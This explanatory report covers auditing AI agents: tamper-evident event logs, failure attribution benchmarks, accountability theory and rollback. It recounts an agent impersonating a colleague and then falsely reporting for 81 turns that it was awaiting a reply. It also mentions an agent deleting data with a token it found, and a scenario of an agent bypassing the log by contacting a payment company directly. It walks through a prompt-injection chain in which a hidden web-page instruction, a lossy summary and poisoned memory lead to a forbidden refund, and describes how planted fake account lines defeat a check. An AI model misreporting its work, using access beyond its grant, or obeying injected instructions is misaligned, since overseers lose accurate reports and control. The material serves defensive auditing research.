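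Explicit approvals appeared in none of the AgentDojo runs, 1.2% of the STAC attacks and 0.4% of the R-Judge records. All the logs gave the order of events, but none had real timestamps. On AgentDojo, the rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, legitimate or not. They caught 70.1% of successful attacks but flagged 29.3% of ordinary runs. In the banking tasks, where making payments is the job, they flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs.

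Without timestamps, nobody can check how old a permission is. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that consent to export data lasts 24 hours, using logs they wrote themselves. The program checking the logs passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged an identical one made 48 hours after consent.

These are benchmark logs, so the figures don't show how often companies' own logs omit approvals. AgentDojo gives the agent only one user message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything later. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from the τ-bench benchmark, where airline and shop agents must get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. The customer gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of those runs. An approval field in a log is therefore useful only if the system asks someone for approval.

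The harness should also record where each piece of text came from as it arrives, because anyone can make text look as if it came from somewhere else. In another test, the rule flagged a payment only if its recipient had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. This reduced the share of ordinary banking runs the rule flagged from 44% to 24%. But an attacker could defeat it by planting one line of text formatted like an account entry, which made 94% of 403 flagged runs pass. When the rule instead accepted a recipient only if the name came back in reply to a lookup the agent had made, none of the planted lines worked. An attacker who controlled the tool that answers the lookup could still succeed.

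### The record, field by field

Shah and Kathrotia build their log around the moments when the harness moves information, because that is when it can lose an instruction or a source. An agent's information sits in the current prompt, the full history of the session, the memory that lasts between sessions, and the outside environment of files and websites. The harness writes a record whenever it moves something between them. This covers eight operations, among them reading a web page, summarising a conversation, saving a memory, making a tool call and handing a task to another agent. Each record has six parts:

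1. Position: the type of operation, the step and session, the time by the harness's clock, and a fingerprint of the previous record, which helps to reveal tampering.
2. Actor and authority: which component acted, which person or organisation is responsible for it, and what permission it used. If somebody approved the action, this part identifies the approval and counts how many times the system has already used it.
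3. Inputs: an identifier and a fingerprint for each piece of information that went in, with labels for how far to trust its source and how confidential it is.
4. Outputs: the same details for whatever came out, plus a pointer to the full text in a separate store.
5. Checks: which checks ran, what they found, and whether ordinary code or a model made each one. The user's instructions that are still in force also go here.
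6. Saved state, for actions and rollbacks: which versions of the files, conversation and memory the system was using, linked to an identifier for any earlier work that the model's server has kept.

An event log must record which component took each action, because this isn't always obvious. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An investigator who assumed that every answer came from a model would blame the wrong component in those runs.

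The third and fourth parts connect the records. When the output of one operation becomes the input of another, the shared identifier lets an investigator trace a claim from a web page to a summary, then to a memory and a refund. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) gives another reason to record inputs: a later reader needs to know what the system relied on when it decided. If an order was marked "delivered" at 10:00 and "disputed" at noon, the reader needs the earlier status to understand a refund made at 10:05.

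Ordinary code can do most of the checks in the fifth part, such as confirming that a summary still contains the order number. It usually can't tell whether a summary has kept the instruction "don't refund clearance goods" if the wording has changed. A model has to check that, so the log also records the model's prompt and answer for someone to review.

The harness writes every record, because a model may misreport what it read. The design assumes that nobody has taken over the harness or the model's server and that the operator will not rewrite the stored records.

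### From a hostile web page to a forbidden refund

Shah and Kathrotia illustrate the record with a chain of five failures. In the refund shop, such a chain might start while the agent is reading about a kettle recall online. The owner has told the agent never to refund clearance goods.

| Step | What happens | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to refund clearance kettles | The page's source and fingerprint, and a label marking it as untrusted |
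| 2 | The page is so long that the harness summarises the conversation, and the summary omits the owner's rule | The owner's rules before the summary, with the missing one marked |
| 3 | The agent saves "clearance kettles qualify for refunds" to memory | A link from the memory to the web page |
| 4 | In a later session, the agent retrieves the memory and refunds a clearance kettle | The refund's details, the permission it used, and a link to the memory |
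| 5 | The harness restores the shop's files, but the model's server keeps its saved work from the session | The version of the files restored, with no fresh identifier for the server's saved work |

An investigator can start with the refund and follow the links back through the memory to the page. The record of the second step shows that the rule was gone before the agent saved anything. The last record shows that the rollback was incomplete. Servers can cache the results of processing earlier text, and those results can influence the model even after the harness removes the text from the prompt.

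A log of tool calls might contain only the page visit and, perhaps weeks later, a refund in another session. Nothing would connect the two, because summarising a conversation isn't a tool call. The fuller record would also show that the refund ran with a valid permission, so the shop would learn that its rule on clearance goods had existed only in the prompt and that no software enforced it. The links show that text from the page reached the session that issued the refund, but not that the model would have refused the refund without it.

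### How hash chaining reveals tampering

An agent with access to the log, or an employee with something to hide, might try to alter it. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and with a sound method it is impractical to construct another text with the same one. In a chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. The hashes in this example are shortened to three characters, while real ones are often 64 characters long:

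| Record | Content | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, clerk approves a refund of 40 dollars | None | 7c1 |
| 2 | 10:01, agent requests the refund | 7c1 | e42 |
| 3 | 10:02, payment company confirms the refund | e42 | 09b |

Suppose someone changes 40 dollars to 400 in record 1. Its hash becomes b58, but record 2 still contains the original hash, 7c1, so the two no longer match. If someone deletes record 2, record 3 still contains its hash, e42, which no remaining record has. Swapping two records also breaks the links.

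The last record is less protected because no later record contains its hash. Someone could delete record 3, or change it and recalculate its hash, without breaking a link. A person with full control of the log could change record 1 and recalculate every hash from there on, leaving no visible fault. To catch this, someone outside that person's control must already hold the original final hash, 09b, because the rewritten chain would end in a different one.

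*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a working prototype that deposits hashes outside the company. Each event has eight fields, which include the call the model proposed, the rules that software checked, any human approval, the command that ran and what it changed. The remaining fields identify the information the agent had read, the version of its code and any agent that delegated the task. The recorder combines the hashes of a batch of events (100 in the main tests) into a single hash and posts it on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite.

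The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions everywhere except at the very end of the log. Adding the combined hash for each batch revealed those too. Neither measure could expose a second, internally consistent version of events, but the hashes on the blockchain did so every time.

Named fields also made the log easier to search. In an artificial incident, a text search for rule checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that entry. The designers chose the incident and the questions, and they compared their system with plain text logs, not with a mature audit product.

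A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If an agent finds another key and contacts the payment company directly, the recorder may never receive the event, and the chain will still look intact. Events can also be missing by accident. In tests of *AGATE* on two agent platforms, the logs captured 334 and 328 of the 376 events the researchers expected. Some of the missing events left no trace the software could observe, while others were absent because a rule had stopped the step.

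A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If a dishonest shop writes "clerk approved" when no clerk did, the hash only proves that nobody changed the lie afterwards. An attacker who takes over the computer that writes the log can also add false entries, so nobody can trust the new records, although earlier ones that someone outside has already secured keep their value. For refunds, the shop can also compare the log with the payment company's statement. Any refund that appears only on the statement bypassed the recorder.

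### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built their design as software and compared it with two simpler logs. One held only tool calls. The other followed the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for tracing what software does. Of the 240 runs, 120 were free of faults and included approved actions, summaries and clean rollbacks. The other 120 contained planted faults in six groups of 20:

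- web content with a forged source
- instructions lost in a summary
- memories stripped of their source
- approvals reused after a rollback
- rollbacks that left the server's saved work in place
- worker agents breaking limits on their permissions or on untrusted data

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Fault-free runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
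| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's record, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| The same record, with checks by a model added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry version wrongly flagged so many runs because it kept no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked unauthorised. Kekatos and colleagues had encountered the same problem. Checks by a model mattered when a summary had lost an instruction by rewording it, because exact matching missed those cases.

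The test favors the design because Shah and Kathrotia planted faults of the kinds their fields record and also wrote the checks that read those fields. A log with no field for counting the uses of an approval will do badly at finding reused approvals. The scores also depend on the mix of faults. The tool-only log scored 16.7%, the score for exposing just one of six equal groups, and would have done much better if half the faults had been plainly wrong tool calls. Real failures will include kinds that nobody planned for, such as a model misinterpreting an accurate order.

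None of the 120 fault-free runs produced a false alarm, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the design still needs testing with live models on production systems.

Their results with parts of the record removed are more useful because they compare versions of the same log. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the share of faulty runs traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the details of authority and saved state, and to 83.3% without the comparison of instructions before and after a summary. These figures depend on the same planted faults, but they suggest that the links are worth adding early. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that developers start with tool calls and approvals, then add the links, and leave summaries and rollbacks until later.

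### Storage, personal data and separate logs

Records averaged 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test, so a run with a thousand of them needs about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte, not counting the full text. Writing a record typically took 12 to 22 microseconds, or 82 for a summary. Having a model check whether a summary kept the user's instructions takes far longer, and Shah and Kathrotia haven't measured the overhead on real failures.

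Screenshots are a bigger problem. An agent that works through a screen may need an image for each step, and a thousand full images take hundreds of megabytes or more. The harness can recover the output of many commands by running them again, but it can't recapture a screen that has changed. Storing only part of each image saves space but may cut out important evidence, such as a pop-up that misled the agent.

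The log will also contain personal data, such as a customer's name, address and complaint. Deleting a whole record would break the chain, so both designs keep the full text outside it and put only a hash inside. The shop can then erase an email without breaking the chain, but the log will then prove only that some text existed. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event's text with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events receives three keys. But the software derives those keys from a single batch key. Anyone who obtains it, for example through a court order, can read every event in the batch, and the company must destroy or replace it to make an erasure final. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European privacy law.

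Deciding how long to keep the text is a separate difficulty, even where the law sets a minimum period for logs. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep any conversation that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory lasts, because otherwise the memory would link to a deleted conversation. If an agent remembered a preference from a customer conversation for five years, the harness would have to keep that conversation for five years too. Giving memories an expiry date would limit this, but would be somewhat less convenient.

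When two companies' agents work together, each company usually keeps its own log and may have a reason to alter it. Suppose the shop's agent asks a courier's agent to redirect a parcel, and the parcel disappears. In Agent Flight Recorder, the courier's record would include the hash of the shop's request and a signed statement of what the shop had authorised. If the batch hashes were on a blockchain, an outsider could check both logs without trusting either company. Agent Flight Recorder estimates the cost at 2.30 dollars for 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain. It says that a timestamping service or a shared public register may be cheaper and simpler if the companies agree on one beforehand. A shop and its regular courier could easily do that in their contract, which would also have to require both sides to keep and disclose the underlying text, because a hash alone doesn't show what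 happened.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Many models write out some reasoning before they act. This reasoning is probably better evidence of why they acted than a later explanation, such as the PocketOS agent's "confession", but it may still omit whatever influenced the choice.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone reading only those reports would conclude that Alex was slow to answer, but a record of the message's actual recipient shows the mistake immediately.

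Agent Flight Recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and versions, can expose private or proprietary material, and may be covered by a provider contract that forbids customers to log it. Where a company is allowed to keep the reasoning, though, doing so seems worthwhile, because a mention of the hidden instruction could help an investigator work out where to look. The log should then label the reasoning as the model's statement and keep it separate from what the harness observed.

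### Shared tracing standards

A common format would let one company's tools read another's logs. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the main attempt at one, but they are mostly meant to help engineers find slow or failing steps. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* introduces them with the example of an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's name and version, the model, the conversation, the amount of text processed and any error. Recording prompts and replies is optional and comes with a warning that they probably contain personal information. This version, from before the conventions moved to a new repository in June 2026, has no field for who approved an action or what authority covered it. Shah and Kathrotia, writing in November, likewise found no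 labels for how far to trust a source and no count of how often the system had used an approval. The conventions also list the fields that help software decide which traces to keep. A sample of traces is enough for measuring speed, but an audit log that drops records at random may lose the record of a disputed refund.

The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in each of the five versions from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells developers of older tracing software not to switch to the new names by default, so two products that follow the conventions may label the same fact differently. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of 21 August the conventions were still marked "Development" in the new repository, which had no official release. Datadog's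 monthly summary, *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), mentions no stable release in its editions up to October.

A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, defines a hash-chained log format for agents. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the format has no mechanism for depositing hashes on a public ledger, and the draft came with no published evaluation.

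Shah and Kathrotia note that existing tracing systems can carry the records they describe, so developers can add fields for approvals and sources now, although other companies' software won't be able to interpret those fields. Developers also have to maintain the connection between each agent framework and the log as the framework changes. A broken connection is easy to overlook because, as OpenTelemetry (2026) points out, an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting.

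## Finding which component made the decisive error

A complete log of a failed job may hold hundreds of events, most of them correct or harmless. A person or program then has to identify the agent responsible and the decisive error step, a task researchers call failure attribution. The decisive error step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the job succeed, with everything before it kept the same and everything after it allowed to change.

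*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten rankings. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a correct table, with *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, an agent called Assistant compared the rankings but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the system reported five shared films instead of the correct six.

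Step 12 can't be the decisive error because the table was right. Correcting the count at step 19 would have rescued the run, but so would reading the table correctly at step 16, which came earlier. The decisive error is therefore step 16, and Assistant made it. A developer who saw only the wrong count might have replaced the search tool, which was working.

### Why the step is hard to find

When an ordinary program fails, it often stops with an error message that points to the faulty line. But an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

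Tracing messages between agents isn't enough either, because a log can show that one agent sent a result to another but not whether the second agent used or understood it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. An agent then misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Tracing that answer back to its source would lead to the program, even though the agent made the error.

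The definition is harder to apply when a run contains several mistakes. Suppose the refund shop's lookup agent opens the wrong order and its payment agent separately doubles the amount. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong refund, so no single step is decisive under the definition. Now suppose the coordinator forgets to pass on the rule against refunding clearance goods, and the reviewer, who should check that rule, also misses it. Correcting either mistake would have stopped the refund. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that several steps can meet the definition like this. The usual convention is to pick the earliest, which here is the coordinator's.

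Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would pick the reviewer's mistake, because they don't count a mistake as decisive if a later component still has the job of catching it. Both conventions are reasonable, since the coordinator's mistake shows where the trouble began and the reviewer's shows which safeguard failed. The shop would probably want to fix both. But the same answer from a tool can be right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

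Sometimes the fault lies in the system's design rather than in any one component. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs, in which poor coordination and system design did as much harm as individual models' errors. If the shop's handover form has no place for the owner's restrictions, using a better model as the coordinator may not help much.

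Experts also disagree about individual runs. When Chen and colleagues had experts label failures independently, agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts settled the doubtful cases together, so a tool's score on such a benchmark partly measures how well it reproduces their judgement calls.

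### How DeFA traces a failure

Most of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs labelled by hand. *StepFinder* (2026) counts 126 runs from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-crafted ones. Runs from the automatically generated systems average 9 steps, and those from the hand-crafted systems average 29. In the original study, the best method for locating the step with the decisive error was right in 14.2% of cases.

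DeFA, published in October 2026, does not ask a model to pick the step straight from the record. It first works out how the steps depend on one another:

1. It shortens very long entries but keeps each step's number, its author and the facts in it.
2. A model infers the system's conventions, for example that a tool's reply follows the request for it. Ordinary code then uses these rules to link requests to replies and delegated tasks to the work done on them.
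3. If the run is long, DeFA divides it into segments. The model reads one segment in full at a time, alongside summaries of the others.
4. The model adds a link wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one. Each link includes a note of what the earlier step supplied and how the later step used it. Together with the links from stage 2, these form the event dependency graph.
5. The model goes through every step and lists those that may conflict with the task or omit something necessary.
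6. It traces each suspect back to its sources and forward to its effects, noting whether later steps repeated, amplified or corrected the problem. The result is the failure propagation graph. In the film example, this graph links step 12 to step 16 and step 16 to step 19.
7. The model compares the suspects. For each one, it judges whether a correct alternative was available at that point and whether taking it would have rescued the run. It then picks a step, and the log supplies the name of the agent.

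This takes an average of 8.73 model calls per run. DeFA doesn't rerun anything, so its judgement in stage 7 is a prediction.

Much of the accuracy seems to come from the notes on how steps used information. When Deng and colleagues removed the propagation links and their explanations from the final comparison but kept the same suspects, the share of steps DeFA got right on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Guo and colleagues' system, BLADE, gained little from links alone. Telling its model which steps depended on which changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points across four sets of runs. Adding a check on whether each agent had used its source faithfully raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set. The two results are compatible because DeFA's links already explain how the information was used.

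DeFA can also fail before its final comparison. The step with the decisive error was among the final suspects in 83.2% of runs, so in about one run in six the comparison could not pick it. When that step was included, DeFA picked it about 63% of the time.

### Natural and planted errors

*Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark, has 12,326 failed runs with planted errors. Its designers exactly replay the opening of a successful run and then insert an error, so they know where the failure began. Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on all 184 runs of Who&When and on 300 text runs from Pro. On Pro, they scored the choice of agent only on the 89 runs from systems with several agents. These are their results with the model GLM-5.2:

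| Method | Right agent, Who&When | Right step, Who&When | Right agent, Pro | Right step, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model the whole record and asking | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Best competing method in each column | 63.6% | 43.5% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Simply asking the model worked almost four times as well on Pro as on Who&When, so the gap between DeFA's two step scores probably reflects the benchmarks more than DeFA. In a Pro run, everything before the planted error comes from a run that succeeded, so the first thing that looks badly wrong is likely to be the decisive error. Natural failures often contain several mistakes, some harmless or corrected later. BLADE's results fit this explanation. When BLADE flagged an agent's decision as misusing its source, that decision was the decisive error in 59.5% of cases on one large group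 of Pro runs, but in only 11.9% on Who&When.

Planted errors can also leave accidental clues. In 636 of the 811 runs in that group, Guo and colleagues found that the planted step was identifiable because it was the only event that didn't match the system's own progress notes. They removed the notes before testing, and BLADE still found the right step in 80.9% of those runs, so the clues can't be the only reason planted errors are easier to find.

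Who&When is the better guide to real failures, but it's unclear how much of the improvement since 2025 is due to methods like DeFA. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted current models directly. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short runs and 35.7% of the long ones. At those rates it would score about 47% on the whole benchmark, not far below DeFA. The comparison is rough, because the percentages imply that only 63 short and 28 long runs were tested, and the studies used different models and prompts. Still, GLM-5.2's 17.9% looks low by comparison. That score rises to 46.7% if a neighbouring step also counts as right, so the model often chose a step close to the right one.

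Zheng and colleagues also found signs that small models' internal activity contains more information about the decisive error than their answers do. Qwen 7B named the right step in 12.7% of short runs when given the steps one at a time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity found it in 47.6%. The classifier was trained on labelled failures, so it may partly have learned which kinds of step are usually labelled as the decisive error.

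Long runs, where a person would most want help, remain the main weakness. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the step with the decisive error only 17.2% of the time.

An uncertain diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that revises an agent's written instructions after failures. The agent's completion rate on new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system used its own failure analysis. A wrong diagnosis there leads to little worse than bad advice. But if a shop automatically withdrew permissions from whichever agent DeFA named, it would restrict the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, judging by the Who&When results.

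### Changing a step and running it again

A more direct test is to correct the suspected step. The tester keeps the history before that step fixed, replaces the action with a correct one and lets the system continue. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the step as the decisive error if the run then succeeds.

A tester can't conclude much from a single rerun. Agents can make different choices on the same task, so a rerun may succeed by luck or fail because of a new mistake. Suppose the shop's agents would succeed in four out of ten reruns without any correction. One success after a correction would then be weak evidence that the correction helped. The tester needs several reruns with the correction and several without it.

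Testing every step of a 30-step run five times takes 150 reruns. Many start partway through, so they amount to nearly 80 complete runs, and the uncorrected reruns would double that. Somebody also has to write a correct action for each step. A rerun repeats the run's effects, so the shop would pay the customer again unless it had a test copy of its payment system. Any website the agents read may also have changed since the original run.

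Chen and colleagues reduced the number of reruns by having a model first choose a few candidate steps from the record. This raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more of their 220 failed runs. That is a small improvement for the effort of keeping a working copy of every system, though their reruns were fairly simple.

Many researchers instead use a model to predict what a correction would do. Liao and colleagues do this for at most four candidates per run, and they point out that the people who labelled Who&When also relied on expert judgement. Many of the answers that the benchmark treats as correct are therefore untested predictions. *AgenTracer* uses reruns and planted errors to label a large set of failures, then trains a small model on them to diagnose new failures without rerunning anything.

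Diagnosing a failure by running checks works better where the checks are easy and repeatable, as in software. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a model that investigates failed programming tasks by executing code and running tests. Its best version reached an agreement score of 0.833 with human labels, compared with 0.929 between people. Its task was easier than finding one step among dozens, because it only had to sort failures into types, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task. The benefit of running code varied between models.

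### What fuller records add

Who&When's records contain what each agent wrote but not everything it had been given to read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its 184 cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a record. They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems. Its records include every agent's full input, the results from its tools, and a description of the system's design and settings. They then removed parts of the record to see how much each contributed:

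| What the diagnosing agent could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter because a list of outputs shows the order in which agents acted, but not whether an agent ignored an instruction or never received it. The results support Shah and Kathrotia's recommendation that event logs keep the links between inputs and outputs. The failures studied here occurred naturally, whereas Shah and Kathrotia planted the faults in their 240 runs.

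Even with the full record, the diagnosing agent picked the right step only about 30% of the time. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But the agent had been told the correct answer to the task, and without it, accuracy fell to 26.1%. Someone investigating a disputed refund may not know the correct answer either. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, a system with a central coordinator, accuracy was 8% for decisive errors in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third.

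### Causing a failure and answering for it

Suppose tracing shows that the shop's payment agent misread 40 dollars as 400. The misreading caused the wrong refund, since a correct reading at that step would have led to the right one. But this finding doesn't settle who deserves moral blame, which depends largely on what people knew and could control, or who has to bear the loss, which depends on the law and the shop's contracts.

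Failure attribution is also limited to the steps in the record, so it misses decisions people made before the run began. For the PocketOS deletion, a tool like DeFA would probably identify the agent's decision to use the token it had found, or the deletion request itself. It could not identify the decision to create such a powerful token, or Railway's decision to run deletions without confirmation and store backups with the data. An article on AIhub warns that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from such human decisions, including where to set its permissions.

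### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Some researchers think the difficulty goes deeper than incomplete records. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that for some combinations of people and AI agents, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility exists. They give each person and each agent a share of the responsibility for an outcome and set four requirements:

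- Attributability: anyone with a share must have had a causal effect on the outcome.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share may be larger than the probability they could have assigned to the outcome, given what they knew and what they did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share must reach some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent, such as a doctor correcting a diagnostic model that then adjusts its advice. Each AI agent gets an independence score, which is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second is how unpredictable its beliefs are given the supervisor's.

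Let *a* be the lowest independence score among the AI agents in such loops, and *n* the number of participants in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the participants in that loop, and that none of them can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. The foreseeability requirement therefore limits each participant's share to 1 − *a*, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold they call the accountability horizon.

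With three participants, the threshold is about 0.667. If *a* is 0.7, each participant can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least a tenth of it belongs to nobody. A later audit wouldn't help, because it can't change what anyone could have foreseen at the time.

The result assumes that each agent's behaviour is at least approximately a mixture of following human wishes and acting on its own. It also assumes that the feedback settles into one stable pattern, that who influences whom stays fixed, and that participants can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they causally affect it.

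The theorem often doesn't cover ordinary deployments. If the refund agent proposes a payment and a clerk makes the final decision, influence runs only from the agent to the clerk, so the theorem doesn't apply. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves exempt a system in which officials review AI drafts before acting.

Where a loop does exist, the threshold is hard to reach because it is never below 0.5, the value for one person and one agent. An agent would exceed it only if more than half its actions were ones its supervisor would be very unlikely to choose. A refund agent that issues a thousand routine refunds without asking scores low, because the clerk would have issued them too. In the paper's two worked examples with loops, both with invented numbers, a hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621 against a threshold of 0.667. The trading system crosses it only after the researchers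 increase its agents' independence. The researchers also simulated 3,000 artificial systems to check that the formulas are consistent, but they acknowledge that this is not evidence that real systems fit the model.

People outside a loop can probably affect its outcomes too. The shop's owner may take no part in individual refunds, but could have prevented the 400-dollar refund by setting a 50-dollar limit. The owner therefore affected the outcome and could bear the leftover responsibility.

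The foreseeability requirement is the weakest part of the argument. A driver who reads messages at the wheel might have a one in 100,000 chance of killing somebody on that trip. If she does, the requirement limits her share of the responsibility to 0.001%, even though no AI is involved. Courts more often ask whether a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm, and they don't reduce the driver's liability to match the odds. Similarly, a manager who can't follow an agent's reasoning can still foresee that an agent with an unlimited refund tool will eventually overpay someone.

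Rare accidents also undermine the other half of the result, that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. The proof assumes that the participants' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which they don't in the driver's case.

Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their impossibility result may not hold if groups can bear responsibility together. They also mention joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. The theorem is more persuasive as a warning about splitting blame into individual shares than as a general limit on accountability.

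### Answering without a full causal account

The law often holds someone responsible before anyone has worked out exactly what caused the harm. Employers generally have to compensate people their employees harm in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A customer the shop charged twice doesn't need to show which of its four agents misread the order. The EU AI Act likewise places its duties on the companies that supply or use a system. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI could apologise to Australia without first dividing the blame between its model and its staff.

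This works only if the answerable party has some real power over what happens. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that generating another AI decision takes few resources, while holding someone to account for it requires attention to the particular case. It argues that organisations respond by keeping up the appearance of responsibility, usually through human review. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) similarly objects that the human reviewer in government often appears only at the end of the process, after other people's objectives and constraints have shaped the results.

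A clerk who approves hundreds of refunds a day has little of that power, while the shop's owner has much more and can also repay the customer.

If the shop wants the model's supplier or the payment company to share the loss after the customer is refunded, it may have to show that their component was at fault. A tool that picks the wrong step in nearly half of natural failures would provide weak evidence, and the supplier may have its own log. The shop would do better to agree in advance, in its contracts, who pays for which kinds of failure.

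## Undoing what an agent has done

After a shop finds out which agent misread 40 dollars as 400, it still has to get the money back. To do that, it needs either a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, or a compensating action, which offsets an effect that can't be erased. For example, if the shop charges a customer by mistake and then refunds her, the refund is a compensating action. She has her money back, but the charge and the refund both stay on her statement.

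### Where a mistake can remain

Suppose a company uses an agent to book business trips, and an employee called Sam Lee needs to visit a customer. The agent looks Sam up in the staff directory, buys a flight for $400, books a hotel for $300, saves an itinerary and emails Sam a confirmation. The email bounces because the directory lists two people called Sam Lee, and the agent picked the one who left last month. It booked the trip from his old travel request, so nobody will use the flight or the hotel.

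The mistake now exists in four places:

- The agent's context, the text the model is working from, contains the wrong Sam's details.
- Its memory, which lasts between sessions, may now link the name Sam Lee to the wrong person.
- The company's own files include a useless itinerary.
- In the outside world, the airline and the hotel hold bookings and the company's card has two charges.

The company controls the context, the memory and the files, so it can restore them from copies. Correcting memory is difficult, though, because the agent may have based summaries or other memories on a wrong entry. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in a typical agent stops a deleted record from surviving in material derived from it. The paper surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It found that researchers had paid more attention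 to storing and retrieving that information than to recovering it, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability". The survey covers research rather than products, but it suggests that developers have few tested designs to copy.

Restoring the agent's own information often wouldn't be enough anyway. Wang and colleagues, who studied the agent that renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", had a model annotate 95 failed runs. Going back to just before the original error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Similarly, if the harness only takes the travel agent back to the directory search, it may well pick the same Sam.

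### Four classes of reversibility

Whether the company can repair the outside world depends on what the agent did there. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions don't change the world, so there is nothing to undo. An example is reading a file.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a newly created file undoes its creation.
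- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but another action can make the result acceptable. An agent can cancel a booked ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much. An example is deleting the only copy of some data.

Engineers normally use "idempotent" more broadly, for any action that has no further effect when repeated. Setting a price to 50 dollars is idempotent in that sense, even though doing it the first time can change the price.

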